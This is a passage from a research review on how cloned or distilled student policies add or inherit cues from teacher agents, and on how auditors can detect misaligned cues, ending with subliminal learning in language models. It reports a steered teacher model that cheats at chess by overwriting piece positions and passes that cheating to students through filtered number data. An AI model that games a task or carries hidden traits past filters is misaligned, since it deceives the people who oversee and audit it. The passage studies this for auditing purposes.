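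Speed can play the same role as the previous action. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in a driving simulator. The teacher was a program that could read the simulator's map and the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. The student drove using one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary at the next moment, so the student learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. It then stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The paper describes the teacher's rules for slowing or stopping for pedestrians, turns and the vehicle in front, but no rule for staying still because the car is already still. The student therefore probably added this cue.

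Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most scenarios 10 hours of driving gave better results than 50 or 100. This is probably because extra recordings mostly repeat common situations and add few rare ones.

As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the same network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to extract visual cues such as traffic lights and free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

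Codevilla and colleagues also compared two students that differed only in their random seed. One had more collisions. The other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger, and an auditor who saw only this student might attribute its caution to the teacher. Training several students on the same recordings can reveal such chance traits, because the recordings don't determine a trait that only some of the students show. Cloning may still have added a trait that they all show, if every student found the same shortcut.

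### Covariate shift or a hidden cause?

Spencer and colleagues accept that students come to rely on such cues but reject the causal explanation. In causal theory, a state and an action are confounded if P(action | do(state)) differs from P(action | state), typically because of a hidden common cause. Spencer and colleagues found no confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because the student could observe every variable. Cloning would recover the teacher's policy if the student could represent it and had unlimited recordings covering every combination of features.

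Their own diagnosis is covariate shift driven by feedback. A student with limited data or capacity relies on features that predict the teacher's actions well in most recorded states. Once the student acts for itself, each wrong action becomes part of its next observation and makes the same mistake more likely. For example, a car that brakes by mistake keeps braking because it has just braked.

Spencer and colleagues cloned trained agents on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recorded episodes for each. In nearly every case, the student's reward was within the teacher's margin of error. On a simulated walker, for example, the student averaged 5,349 against the teacher's 5,496. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it averaged only 3,353 against 4,186, but with large variation. Spencer's team also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning performed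 poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes. Some of the early failures may therefore reflect poor training. But they consider the standard tasks too easy to reproduce the errors of real driving, so their results do not show that added cues are rare in driving.

The requirement that recordings cover every combination of features is also hard to meet. If a brake light comes on at the same instant as the brake, even unlimited recordings of the teacher's driving would never show one without the other.

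What could fix the student depends on the diagnosis. If the student can represent the teacher's policy, more recordings may be enough. If it cannot, but the teacher at least occasionally visits every state the student will reach, Spencer and colleagues propose giving more weight to recordings from states that the student visits more often than the teacher does. A state that accounts for 0.1% of the teacher's steps and 10% of the student's would count 100 times as much. The engineer can estimate these shares by running the student in a simulator, without querying the teacher. If the student reaches states that the teacher never visits, Spencer and colleagues consider querying the teacher unavoidable.

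They concede that the effects of a cause hidden from the student would persist even with unlimited data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that cloning can reach the teacher's performance if there is no unobserved confounding, but has no such guarantee otherwise. An experimenter can therefore distinguish covariate shift from a hidden cause by adding recordings in which the suspect cue and the other observed features favour different actions. A failure due to covariate shift should shrink, but if the teacher's reason is hidden from the student, the student will still fall short of the teacher's performance.

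Tasks with a single decision give a cleaner test because errors cannot compound. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a choice of route to show that methods designed to withstand covariate shift cannot correct for a hidden cause. In a simplified case, one of two roads is blocked each morning, each equally often, and the teacher hears on the radio which one it is. The recordings omit the radio, so the student can only learn to choose each road half the time. This matches the recorded frequencies perfectly, but the student gets stuck on half of all mornings, and more recordings do not help. If the recordings include the weather, and rain usually means that the first road is blocked, the student will choose by the rain, a cue the teacher never used.

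The student has added a cue under either diagnosis, but the diagnoses differ on whether better recordings could fix the problem. More records of the same kind probably could not fix it for the COMPAS score, because outsiders lack most of the variables.

### Robot policies since 2025

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes how such policies can come to rely on the camera's viewpoint, the background or the lighting. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts like these to the structure of the large training datasets, which combine many smaller collections that have limited diversity and little in common with each other. The look of a scene can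 then reveal the robot's task, so a policy can act on the scene and ignore the instruction.

Some tasks require memory, but memory also exposes a policy to more irrelevant cues. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that discovers an object's weight is off-centre while lifting it. The robot should use this information in the next grasp, when the evidence is no longer visible. But *Workspace Models* (2026) warns that long histories contain irrelevant details that correlate with the next action, and robot data are usually too limited for a policy to learn to ignore them. *BPP* (2026) adds that hiding past actions is not enough, because a policy can also rely on irrelevant patterns in the sequence of observations. Its method uses a vision-language model to select past images that show task-relevant events and conditions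 the policy on those.

Other remedies collect evidence of what mattered to a human teacher. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. The robot may learn to move to a place next to the bowl, and the researchers' tests of existing methods showed that this could leave it unable to do the task without the bowl. Their method lets the human attach markers to the relevant objects and describe what matters in words. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) record where human players and drivers look, and train the student's image-processing layers to respond to the same places.

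These remedies can affect an audit differently. Gaze is evidence of what the teacher attended to, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes look at distractions. Markers show what the person placing them considers relevant. If the teacher is an artificial agent with a misaligned cue, and an engineer marks the features that ought to matter, the student may learn to ignore that cue. This would improve the student's policy, but an auditor who examined only the student would miss the teacher's fault.

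### A shortcut that fits the data exactly

Repeating the previous action fails whenever the teacher changes its action, so the recordings contain at least some evidence against this shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that the recordings do not contradict.

They wanted to correct a large, fixed robot model with a small add-on network. The model proposes an action b. A human operator who sees a problem takes over and performs action h instead. The add-on learns to output the correction h − b, and the robot adds this to the model's proposal. It seems natural to show the add-on the proposal it has to correct. But let f be any rule for choosing an action from the observations. An add-on that receives b can output f − b, and the robot's action is then

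b + (f − b) = f

The add-on's training error is (f − b) − (h − b) = f − h. The model's proposal, b, cancels out, which leaves the same error as a policy cloned directly from the operator. Guo and colleagues prove that the two training problems are equivalent. More takeovers cannot remove the shortcut, because it is an exact solution for a dataset of any size.

In a simulated task in which a robot places a thermal pad, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of cases. Adding a component that saw the large model's proposed action reduced the success rate to 40.0%, while adding one that did not see it raised the rate to 95.0%. These are averages over 10 trials, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The add-on that saw the proposal had to learn the whole task from a small number of takeovers. With many more takeovers and a larger network, it might have become a good policy. The theorem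 shows that training does not make this add-on build on the large model, but it does not show that the add-on must always fail.

Guo and colleagues also point out that each known kind of causal confusion has needed its own remedy, and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one kind works on another. Querying the teacher is the general alternative, but it takes a lot of resources.

### Planting cues in classifiers

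Researchers working with robots and games seldom know which cues the teacher uses. Image classifiers allow more control, because a researcher can plant a cue in the teacher's training data, the student's or both. A classifier also processes each image separately, so one error does not lead to unfamiliar inputs, and compounding errors cannot explain a cue that cloning adds.

Even without planted cues, students often differ from their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distilled classifiers into students with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network and images of handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even with many synthetic images added to the training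 data.

In a simplified version of the second experiment, the student did not match the teacher even on the student's own training data. Agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. When the researchers started the student's weights close enough to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a matching student existed, but training from a random start did not find it. This limits the use of Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only the student with the lowest log loss.

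Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that an auditor could use. They distilled a second student from an independently trained teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as that teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement between a student and its teacher can therefore come from both giving correct answers.

*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tested specific cues with composite images. Each image contains a photograph from one of ten categories, a picture of a clothing item and a box of random pixels covering part of the photograph. The type of clothing and the position of the box can each indicate the photograph's category. Counting the photograph itself, there are three possible cues, which give seven datasets with at least one cue. The researchers trained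 a teacher on each dataset, distilled each teacher into a student on each dataset (49 combinations), and tested every student on all seven.

When the box indicated the category in both the teacher's and the student's data, students learned to use it with almost 100% accuracy and neglected the photographs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the cue that gives the simplest rule. The teachers had the same bias, so in this case the students inherited the cue. But a student could also learn a cue that was missing from its teacher's training data. If the teacher had learned to use the box, and the student's data contained both the box and matching clothing, the teacher used the box to label the images correctly, and the student could learn to predict those labels from the clothing.

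In a second experiment, on strings of bits, the teacher had learned only a hard rule, but the student's data also contained an easy cue that gave the same answer in some or all examples. Students eventually learned the hard rule unless the easy cue was correct in every example. The more often the cue was correct, the longer they took, so stopping training early can leave a student relying on the easy cue.

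Standard distillation compares only the outputs of teacher and student on the given images. Wu and colleagues also tried Jacobian matching, which compares how the outputs change when each pixel changes slightly. Students trained this way were slightly less likely to learn cues found only in their own data. A third method, contrastive distillation, trains the student's internal representation of each image to share as much information as possible with the teacher's. Its students matched the teacher's outputs most closely, and it strongly suppressed reliance on the box when only one of the two datasets contained it.

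Contrastive distillation was slow and lowered accuracy by around 40%, though longer training might have reduced that loss. It also made the student less likely to learn some spurious cues present in both its own data and the teacher's. That is useful in a classifier meant for deployment, but in an audit it could remove the cue the auditor is looking for. Wu and colleagues warn that the effects of these methods vary with the dataset and the type of data.

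Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, give an especially clear example of an added cue, because their teachers make almost no use of it. They distilled large image classifiers that recognise 1,000 categories into smaller students that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some images. The digit matched the bird in the training data (0 for spoonbill, 1 for flamingo and so on) but was random in the test images. The teachers still classified at least 97% of the test images correctly.

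The table compares students trained to match only the teacher's outputs with students trained with SubDistill, a method that also matches the parts of the teacher's internal activity most relevant to the five birds. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Teacher and student | Method | Accuracy with no digits | With digits on half the images | With digits on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and a smaller ResNet18 | Outputs only | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
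| | SubDistill | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 and MobileNetV4 | Outputs only | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| | SubDistill | 96.8% | 92.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 and EfficientFormerV2 | Outputs only | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |
| | SubDistill | 96.4% | 92.1% | 58.3% |

Even when only half the images had digits, the second pair's output-only accuracy fell from 90.0% to 62.7%. If accuracy stayed at 90% on the images without digits, it was only about 35% on the images with them.

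To find out what the students were using, Chormai and colleagues replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the output changed. When every training image had a digit in the corner, the output-only students depended mainly on that corner. In the worst case, the patches that mattered more to the student tended to matter less to the teacher, so an auditor who used the student's important patches to explain the teacher would have looked in the wrong places.

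These accuracies are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers tuned every method on images with random digits, which an engineer who did not know about the cue could not do. But a digit that matches the bird in every training image is an extreme case, and the experiments cover only images with an artificial cue.

### Signs of an added cue

A student that predicts held-out recordings well but performs poorly when it acts for itself may be relying on a cue that cloning added. Small random mistakes can also compound into poor performance, so the auditor should look at how the student fails. Random mistakes should lead to varied failures, whereas an added cue is more likely to cause the same failure repeatedly, such as a car not restarting after it stops.

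Training a second student on the same recordings with fewer inputs gives more specific evidence. The auditor might remove the car's speed, its past positions or the view of the dashboard, then compare both validation loss and performance:

| Validation loss with the extra input | Performance with the extra input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Better | The input contains useful information |
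| Lower | Worse | The student relies on an added cue |
| Higher | Worse | The student has overfitted |

The Pong students in de Haan et al. and the driving students in Wang et al. both fit the second row. In each case, an auditor who saw only the validation losses would have preferred the student with the added cue.

This comparison can miss a cue that still works wherever the auditor runs the student. Chormai and colleagues' students would have looked accurate if the test digits had also matched the birds. The comparison also assumes that the teacher performs well. If the teacher relies on a misaligned cue, removing an input can improve the student's performance by making it lose that cue, when an audit needs the student to keep it. The auditor should therefore check whether removing the input brings the student's behaviour closer to the teacher's, not only whether it raises the return.

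## Recognising cues the student takes over from the teacher

A student may have picked up a misaligned cue from its teacher or learned it from a correlation in the recordings. These two origins can be hard to tell apart, as in the video game Pong.

### Following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. An agent is supposed to track the ball. But the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent can also play well by tracking the opponent.

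In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered a shortcut in Pong by reading a decision tree. Their agents work from a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network, the teacher, learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from this information, and the researchers then distil it into a tree, the student. In the Pong state they examined, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

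The researchers then let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. If the heights are spread evenly over the 156 pixels of the playing area, predicting the ball's height from the paddle's would typically be off by about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so that is usually close enough to hit the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

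Delfosse and colleagues tested the shortcut in two altered games. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In that game, both the concept-based agents and standard deep agents, which learn from pixels, fell to about the level of random play. Part of this drop could be a failure of competence, because a screen without an opponent is unlike anything the agents saw in training.

The other game, LazyEnemy, is a cleaner test. The opponent remains visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer tracks the ball's as the ball approaches the agent. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) say in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that many policies fail in this version.

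Scores in the ordinary game do not reveal the problem. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agents' input and retrained them, the new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. In ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the concept-based agents that could see the opponent and 16.4 for the deep agents, but these differences are within the margins of error.

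### Editing a tree program

Kohler and colleagues distil neural agents into short Python programs. Their method fits a decision tree to the teacher's actions using DAgger, which also records the action the teacher would take in states the student reaches. It then rewrites the tree as a series of if-else tests. Each test compares a feature, or the difference between two features, with a threshold.

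One of their Pong programs has only six tests and scores 15.5 points. Five tests use the ball's position or its distance from the agent's paddle. The sixth uses the opponent's height, and the program reaches it only in some situations. When the researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that test, the program played ordinary Pong equally well and no longer did worse in LazyEnemy.

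The edit changed only one input to one test, so the drop in LazyEnemy must have come from the program's use of the opponent's height. This is strong evidence about the program, but it doesn't show whether the program inherited that cue from its teacher.

### Whose cue is it?

A tree-fitting algorithm chooses the test at each branch that best separates the teacher's actions. Kohler and colleagues report a 99.9% correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle, so a test on either would separate the actions almost equally well. Small accidents in the data could then determine which height the tree uses, regardless of which one the teacher relies on. If the teacher reacts to the ball with a slight delay, the paddle's height might even predict the teacher's moves better than the ball's current height does, because the paddle also trails the ball slightly.

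Finding the opponent's height in such a tree is therefore weak evidence that the teacher uses it. Suppose a tree has a 90% chance of using the opponent's height if its teacher does, and a 50% chance if its teacher relies on the ball. An auditor who starts with even odds and finds the opponent's height in the tree should be only 64% confident that the teacher uses it.

Running the teacher in the altered game would settle whether the student copied the cue or added it itself. Delfosse and colleagues discuss results for deep agents and concept-based agents, but don't separately discuss the network they distilled into the tree. Kohler and colleagues describe how their program performed in LazyEnemy before and after the edit, but not how its neural teacher performed there. The deep agents failed when the opponent was hidden, which is direct evidence of the fault in those agents. A similar fault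 in the trees' teachers is more plausible because they learned the same game, but both trees could still have added the cue themselves.

The tree was still useful because it suggested what to test. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's decision, had marked both paddles and the ball as relevant for the deep agents, but did not indicate that the agents would fail without the opponent. A student can suggest a specific hypothesis about its teacher even if it is poor evidence that the hypothesis is true.

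Another of Kohler and colleagues' examples shows that a student can match its teacher's actions perfectly while using a different cue. They distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator into a program. They describe the rule as a schedule that applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program matched the rule's actions with 100% accuracy, but it chose between the last two doses with a test that involves the crop's biomass, which can stand in for the date because it grows with time.

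An agricultural expert confirmed that the features most important to the program agreed with agronomic principles. The program is therefore a sensible fertilising policy, but the original schedule does not use biomass. If a drought stunted the crop, the schedule would still call for 54 units on day 80, while the program might apply a different dose.

### A fault that teacher and student share

The evidence for inheritance is better in Seaquest, a submarine game. Its manual describes the aim as rescuing divers, but Kohler and colleagues explain that the game rewards agents for killing enemies and not for each diver they bring back. Neither the neural teacher nor the tree program brought collected divers to the surface. When the researchers watched them play, both fought sharks instead.

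One rule added at the top of a program sends the submarine upwards when a diver's horizontal position is above zero. With this rule, the program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the original agent. This result shows how easily an engineer can correct a student whose program is readable, but the evidence that the teacher had the same fault comes from watching it play.

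In Seaquest, unlike in Pong, the fault is visible in ordinary play, so an auditor can find it in the teacher without altering the game. The Seaquest student also never sees the reward that caused the fault, so it probably learned from the teacher's actions to neglect divers. In Pong, the student can directly observe the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle.

An auditor should still check the teacher, because a small tree may leave out something the teacher does only occasionally. If the teacher rescued a few divers, a tree limited to 32 nodes might ignore divers because they explain so few of the teacher's actions.

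### How a teacher acquires a misaligned cue

The shortcut in Pong comes from how the game controls the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues measured the underlying correlation with an agent that moved at random, so a trained agent's habits cannot have caused it. The correlation in CoinRun also came from the game, through the design of its levels.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe another source, which they call policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour creates the correlation. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, though it can remember it, and must travel to the goal of the same colour. It earns 1 point at the correct goal, loses 1 at the wrong one and loses 0.1 for each step.

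An agent that has mastered the maze goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal. Its location now reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. The habit fails only if something moves the agent from one path to the other:

| Signal and current path | Goal chosen by an agent that remembers the signal | Goal chosen by an agent that relies on its location |
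|---|---|---|
| Green, upper path | Green | Green |
| Purple, lower path | Purple | Purple |
| Green, pushed to the lower path | Green | Purple |
| Purple, pushed to the upper path | Purple | Green |

The last two rows are conflict states, which Suau and colleagues produced by adding a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the current policy's experience, could no longer reliably choose the correct goal.

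As in the brake-light example, the formal definition compares what the agent observes with the result of an intervention. Let R be the reward for arriving at the green goal. Under the trained policy,

R(location = green goal) = +1

R(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1

The first reward is always +1 because the agent goes to the green goal only after a green signal. The second depends on which signal the agent saw. A policy confounds a state description, here the location alone, if the two differ in rewards or in what happens next.

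Policy confounding can also make an agent ignore part of its current observation. In another maze, the observation includes the agent's row, but the best route never enters the bottom row. Agents trained with PPO learned to ignore which row they were in and failed when a diversion forced them into the bottom one.

How an agent was trained affects its risk of acquiring such a habit. In all three of Suau and colleagues' small environments, the PPO agents first improved in the altered version, then got worse as they settled on one route. An auditor who cloned an agent early in its training might therefore miss a cue that it uses later.

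Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, kept performing well in the altered maze when the store held 100,000 experiences, but their performance fell too when it held only the latest 10,000. More varied behaviour also helped. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones stopped the PPO agents' performance from dropping in the maze with the coloured signal, but this wasn't enough in a task where the agent had to collect a key and then open a door.

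Random actions should help less in Pong, where the correlation holds even when the agent moves at random. DQN agents also failed there when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent. So an auditor who knows that a teacher explored widely has some reason to expect fewer habits that the teacher created itself, but not fewer cues from the environment.

Suau and colleagues used deliberately simple environments and did not try to establish how common policy confounding is in realistic ones. They cite earlier studies in which agents came to rely on timers, their own posture or sequences of past actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025) adds that work on confounding in imitation learning, including that of de Haan and colleagues, usually concerns correlations the agent did not help create.

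Cloning combines the two situations, because the teacher creates the correlation and the student receives it in the recordings. Suppose one teacher remembers the signal and another relies on its own location. If both follow the same paths in the original maze, their recordings are identical. A student trained on either teacher's recordings may rely on its own location, so its failure on the ice would not show whether its teacher does too.

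### What inheritance requires

A student can learn a teacher's misaligned cue from recordings only if they include conflict states, where following the cue loses reward. That loss tends to weaken the cue when the teacher trains by reinforcement learning, but training a student on a recording of the same mistake strengthens the cue, because behavioural cloning treats the teacher's action as the correct label.

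Recordings of a well-trained agent may contain few conflict states, or none in the maze with two separate paths. An engineer can also remove these states accidentally by keeping only the most successful episodes in order to train a competent student. This discards the episodes in which the teacher failed because it followed its cue.

A student may still learn the teacher's cue when there are no conflict states, because the cue is easy for both to learn. For example, the neural networks that Wu and colleagues trained on composite images shared a tendency to learn simple cues. The audit finding would then be correct, but it would depend on the teacher and student having similar learning biases, so a different type of student might give a different result.

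The student must also be able to perceive the cue. Kohler and colleagues note that if the list of objects in Seaquest omits the submarine's oxygen level, a tree cannot base decisions on it. Their method also removes features that stay constant, which reduces the number in Seaquest from 172 to 54. This makes the trees easier to fit, but a feature that never changes in ordinary play may still affect the teacher when it does change. In Suau and colleagues' maze, for example, if the recordings never include the bottom row, the method would delete the feature that an auditor needs to vary.

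Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail models showed that leaving out a cue may hardly affect fidelity, so an auditor could not tell from high agreement on the recordings whether the student has lost the cue.

Finally, the cue must be about as easy for the student to learn as the intended feature. How easy a feature is to learn depends on the type of student. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance from their agents' input, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural networks did noticeably worse in only one. Unlike the networks, the trees could not work out the relations from the objects' positions. Kohler and colleagues also found that trees limited to testing one feature at a time fell far short of their teachers' performance on Atari games.

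If a teacher relies on a relation that the student tree cannot easily express, the tree may substitute a single feature that correlates with it. If the teacher's misaligned cue is a complicated relation and the intended feature is a simple position, the tree may instead lose the cue and look better aligned than its teacher. An auditor who chooses a simple student for readability therefore also affects which cues it is likely to copy.

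### Patterns that cloning can and cannot copy

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured example of what a student can take over from its teacher's actions. The paper's method hides a fingerprint in a robot policy so that its owner can later recognise unauthorised use. The policies studied generate each short sequence of movements from random noise. The fingerprint replaces this noise with numbers that are derived from a secret key and have the same statistical distribution.

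To test whether cloning copies the fingerprint, the researchers trained students on the actions of fingerprinted teachers, ran the students with ordinary noise, and tried to distinguish them from students of an unmarked teacher. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a marked case scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUCs for two robot models were 0.504 and 0.508, so the fingerprint had disappeared.

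Liu and colleagues also tested a fingerprint that depends on the robot's state. The system uses the state to select one of 20, 80 or 160 fixed adjustments and adds it to the starting noise, so the teacher's movements shift in the same direction whenever the robot returns to a similar state. Cloning partly preserved this pattern, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.87.

A simplified equation shows why the results differ. Write the teacher's action in state s as

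a = f(s) + b(s) + ε

where f(s) is the normal action, b(s) is a shift that depends on the state, and ε is noise that averages zero in every state. The average recorded action in state s is f(s) + b(s), so a student that fits the recordings learns the shift along with the normal action. It may also learn how widely the actions vary, but it cannot reproduce the particular values of ε, because nothing it observes predicts them.

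A misaligned cue resembles b(s), because it makes the teacher's action depend on something in the observation. If the teacher instead misbehaves in response to a signal that the recordings omit, the student cannot learn when to misbehave, just as the student without the radio could not learn which road was blocked. An auditor searching the student for the trigger would therefore not find the real one.

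The comparison is limited evidence about cues. Liu and colleagues' two fingerprints differ in more than their dependence on the state, and the AUC measures how easily the owner can detect a pattern, not how much of it the student has kept. Liu and colleagues also applied the adjustment each time the robot generated new movements, so the students had many examples to learn from. A misaligned cue that affects the teacher's actions only in rare conflict states would give a student far fewer examples.

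### Students that generalise better than their teachers

A student can also perform better than its teacher in unfamiliar situations. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to encourage this by training several students from different starting weights on recordings from a wide range of states, then averaging their outputs.

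One study tested distillation in Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. The teacher's return was 0.92 on the 200 training layouts and 0.74 on unseen ones. A group of ten students, distilled from more varied recordings, matched the teacher on the training layouts but did significantly better on unseen ones. An auditor who compared them only on the training layouts would have found equal returns, and one who used the students' results on new layouts to judge the teacher would have overestimated it.

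Averaging helps because students that agree on the recorded states can make different mistakes in other states, and these partly cancel out. In a simulated robot-arm task, Weltevrede and colleagues trained students with the arm's shoulder in four positions and tested them with it in other positions. A single student scored 0.78 in the tests, an average of ten scored 0.86 and an average of 100 scored 0.98. All scored 1.17 on the training positions. More varied training had a larger effect. Single students trained on two, four and eight positions scored 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 in the tests.

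The researchers also prove a bound on how far the averaged students can fall short of the best possible policy in new situations. In simplified form, it is

shortfall ≤ K × (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

where N is the number of students and κ measures how poorly the training situations cover the new ones. K, C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the task, the networks and the recordings. The proof requires idealised networks and tasks with a particular kind of symmetry, such as the rotations of the robot arm's starting position.

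The most important assumption for an auditor is that the teacher must be optimal in the training situations but can be "arbitrarily bad anywhere else". Two teachers could act identically in training even if one is excellent in new situations and the other is disastrous. Their recordings would be the same, so the same training procedure would produce the same students. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the students' performance in new situations which teacher they came from.

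A student may likewise lose a misaligned cue if the recordings contain no conflict states. This improves the student but hides the teacher's fault from an auditor. The results of Weltevrede and colleagues do not show how often cloning removes such a cue, because they did not test for misaligned cues and the teacher's failures in Four Rooms may reflect a lack of skill in new layouts.

More varied recordings can hide a fault or expose it, depending on what the teacher does in the additional states. For one of their datasets, Weltevrede and colleagues let a separate agent explore for 25 steps on average before the teacher took over, and recorded only the teacher's part. Students learn to act well from these unusual starting points if the teacher does. But if the teacher follows a misaligned cue there, the recordings contain conflict states, and the students are more likely to inherit the cue.

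However, the actions must be the teacher's own. Another dataset mixed the teacher's episodes with the exploring agent's, and students trained to copy the recorded actions did considerably worse because they also learned to imitate the explorer. An auditor of such a student could mistakenly attribute the explorer's behaviour to the teacher.

Averaging the students is less suitable for an audit than for deployment because it can hide a student that inherited the teacher's cue. If nine students follow the intended feature and one follows the cue, their average will usually follow the intended feature. An auditor should therefore examine the students separately.

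## Language-model agents that pass on traits their training data do not show

The Pong and maze examples suggest that a student can pick up its teacher's fault either because the recordings show it or because both agents learn the same cue easily. A student language model can also pick up its teacher's preference from text unrelated to that preference, even after a filter has removed every mention of it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

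### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment on models with public weights in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it that it loves a certain animal. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then further train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They train a control student on numbers from the model without the instruction.

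When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name the teacher's choice more often than the control does. The effect was larger for politicians. One student of Alibaba's Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a teacher's numbers look almost the same as the control's. A simple classifier trained to tell them apart reached an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

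In the replication, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. For three animals (elephant, dog and tiger), the Qwen student named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did.

A teacher can pass on harmful behaviour in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a chess game that the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, then trained three students on its number sequences. The students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (the word pieces or digits a model produces one at a time), which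 contain more information than the numbers it wrote.

### Why matching one output changes another

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about (summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The argument takes only a few lines for squared error, the loss that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) use in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training the teacher changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs used to train the student respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step of size η, which adjusts the weights in the direction that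 reduces the error fastest, changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even if the student's data contains nothing about the trait.

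A model with two weights, u and v, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Its "number" output is u + v and its "animal" output is u. Both weights start at 0, and training the teacher on the animal output raises u to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. Training a student with the same starting weights to match this number raises both its weights by 0.05, so its animal output rises to 0.05. If the student instead starts at u = 0 and v = 0.3, its number output is too high, so training on the same teacher data lowers both weights by 0.1. Its animal output then falls to −0.1, moving away from the teacher's trait.

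The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from identical or nearly identical weights, that the teacher has not moved far from them, and that the student takes a single small step. It gives no minimum size for the effect. If the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs the student trains on, JΔ is zero and nothing transfers. Even when the student's weights do move slightly, its behaviour may not visibly change.

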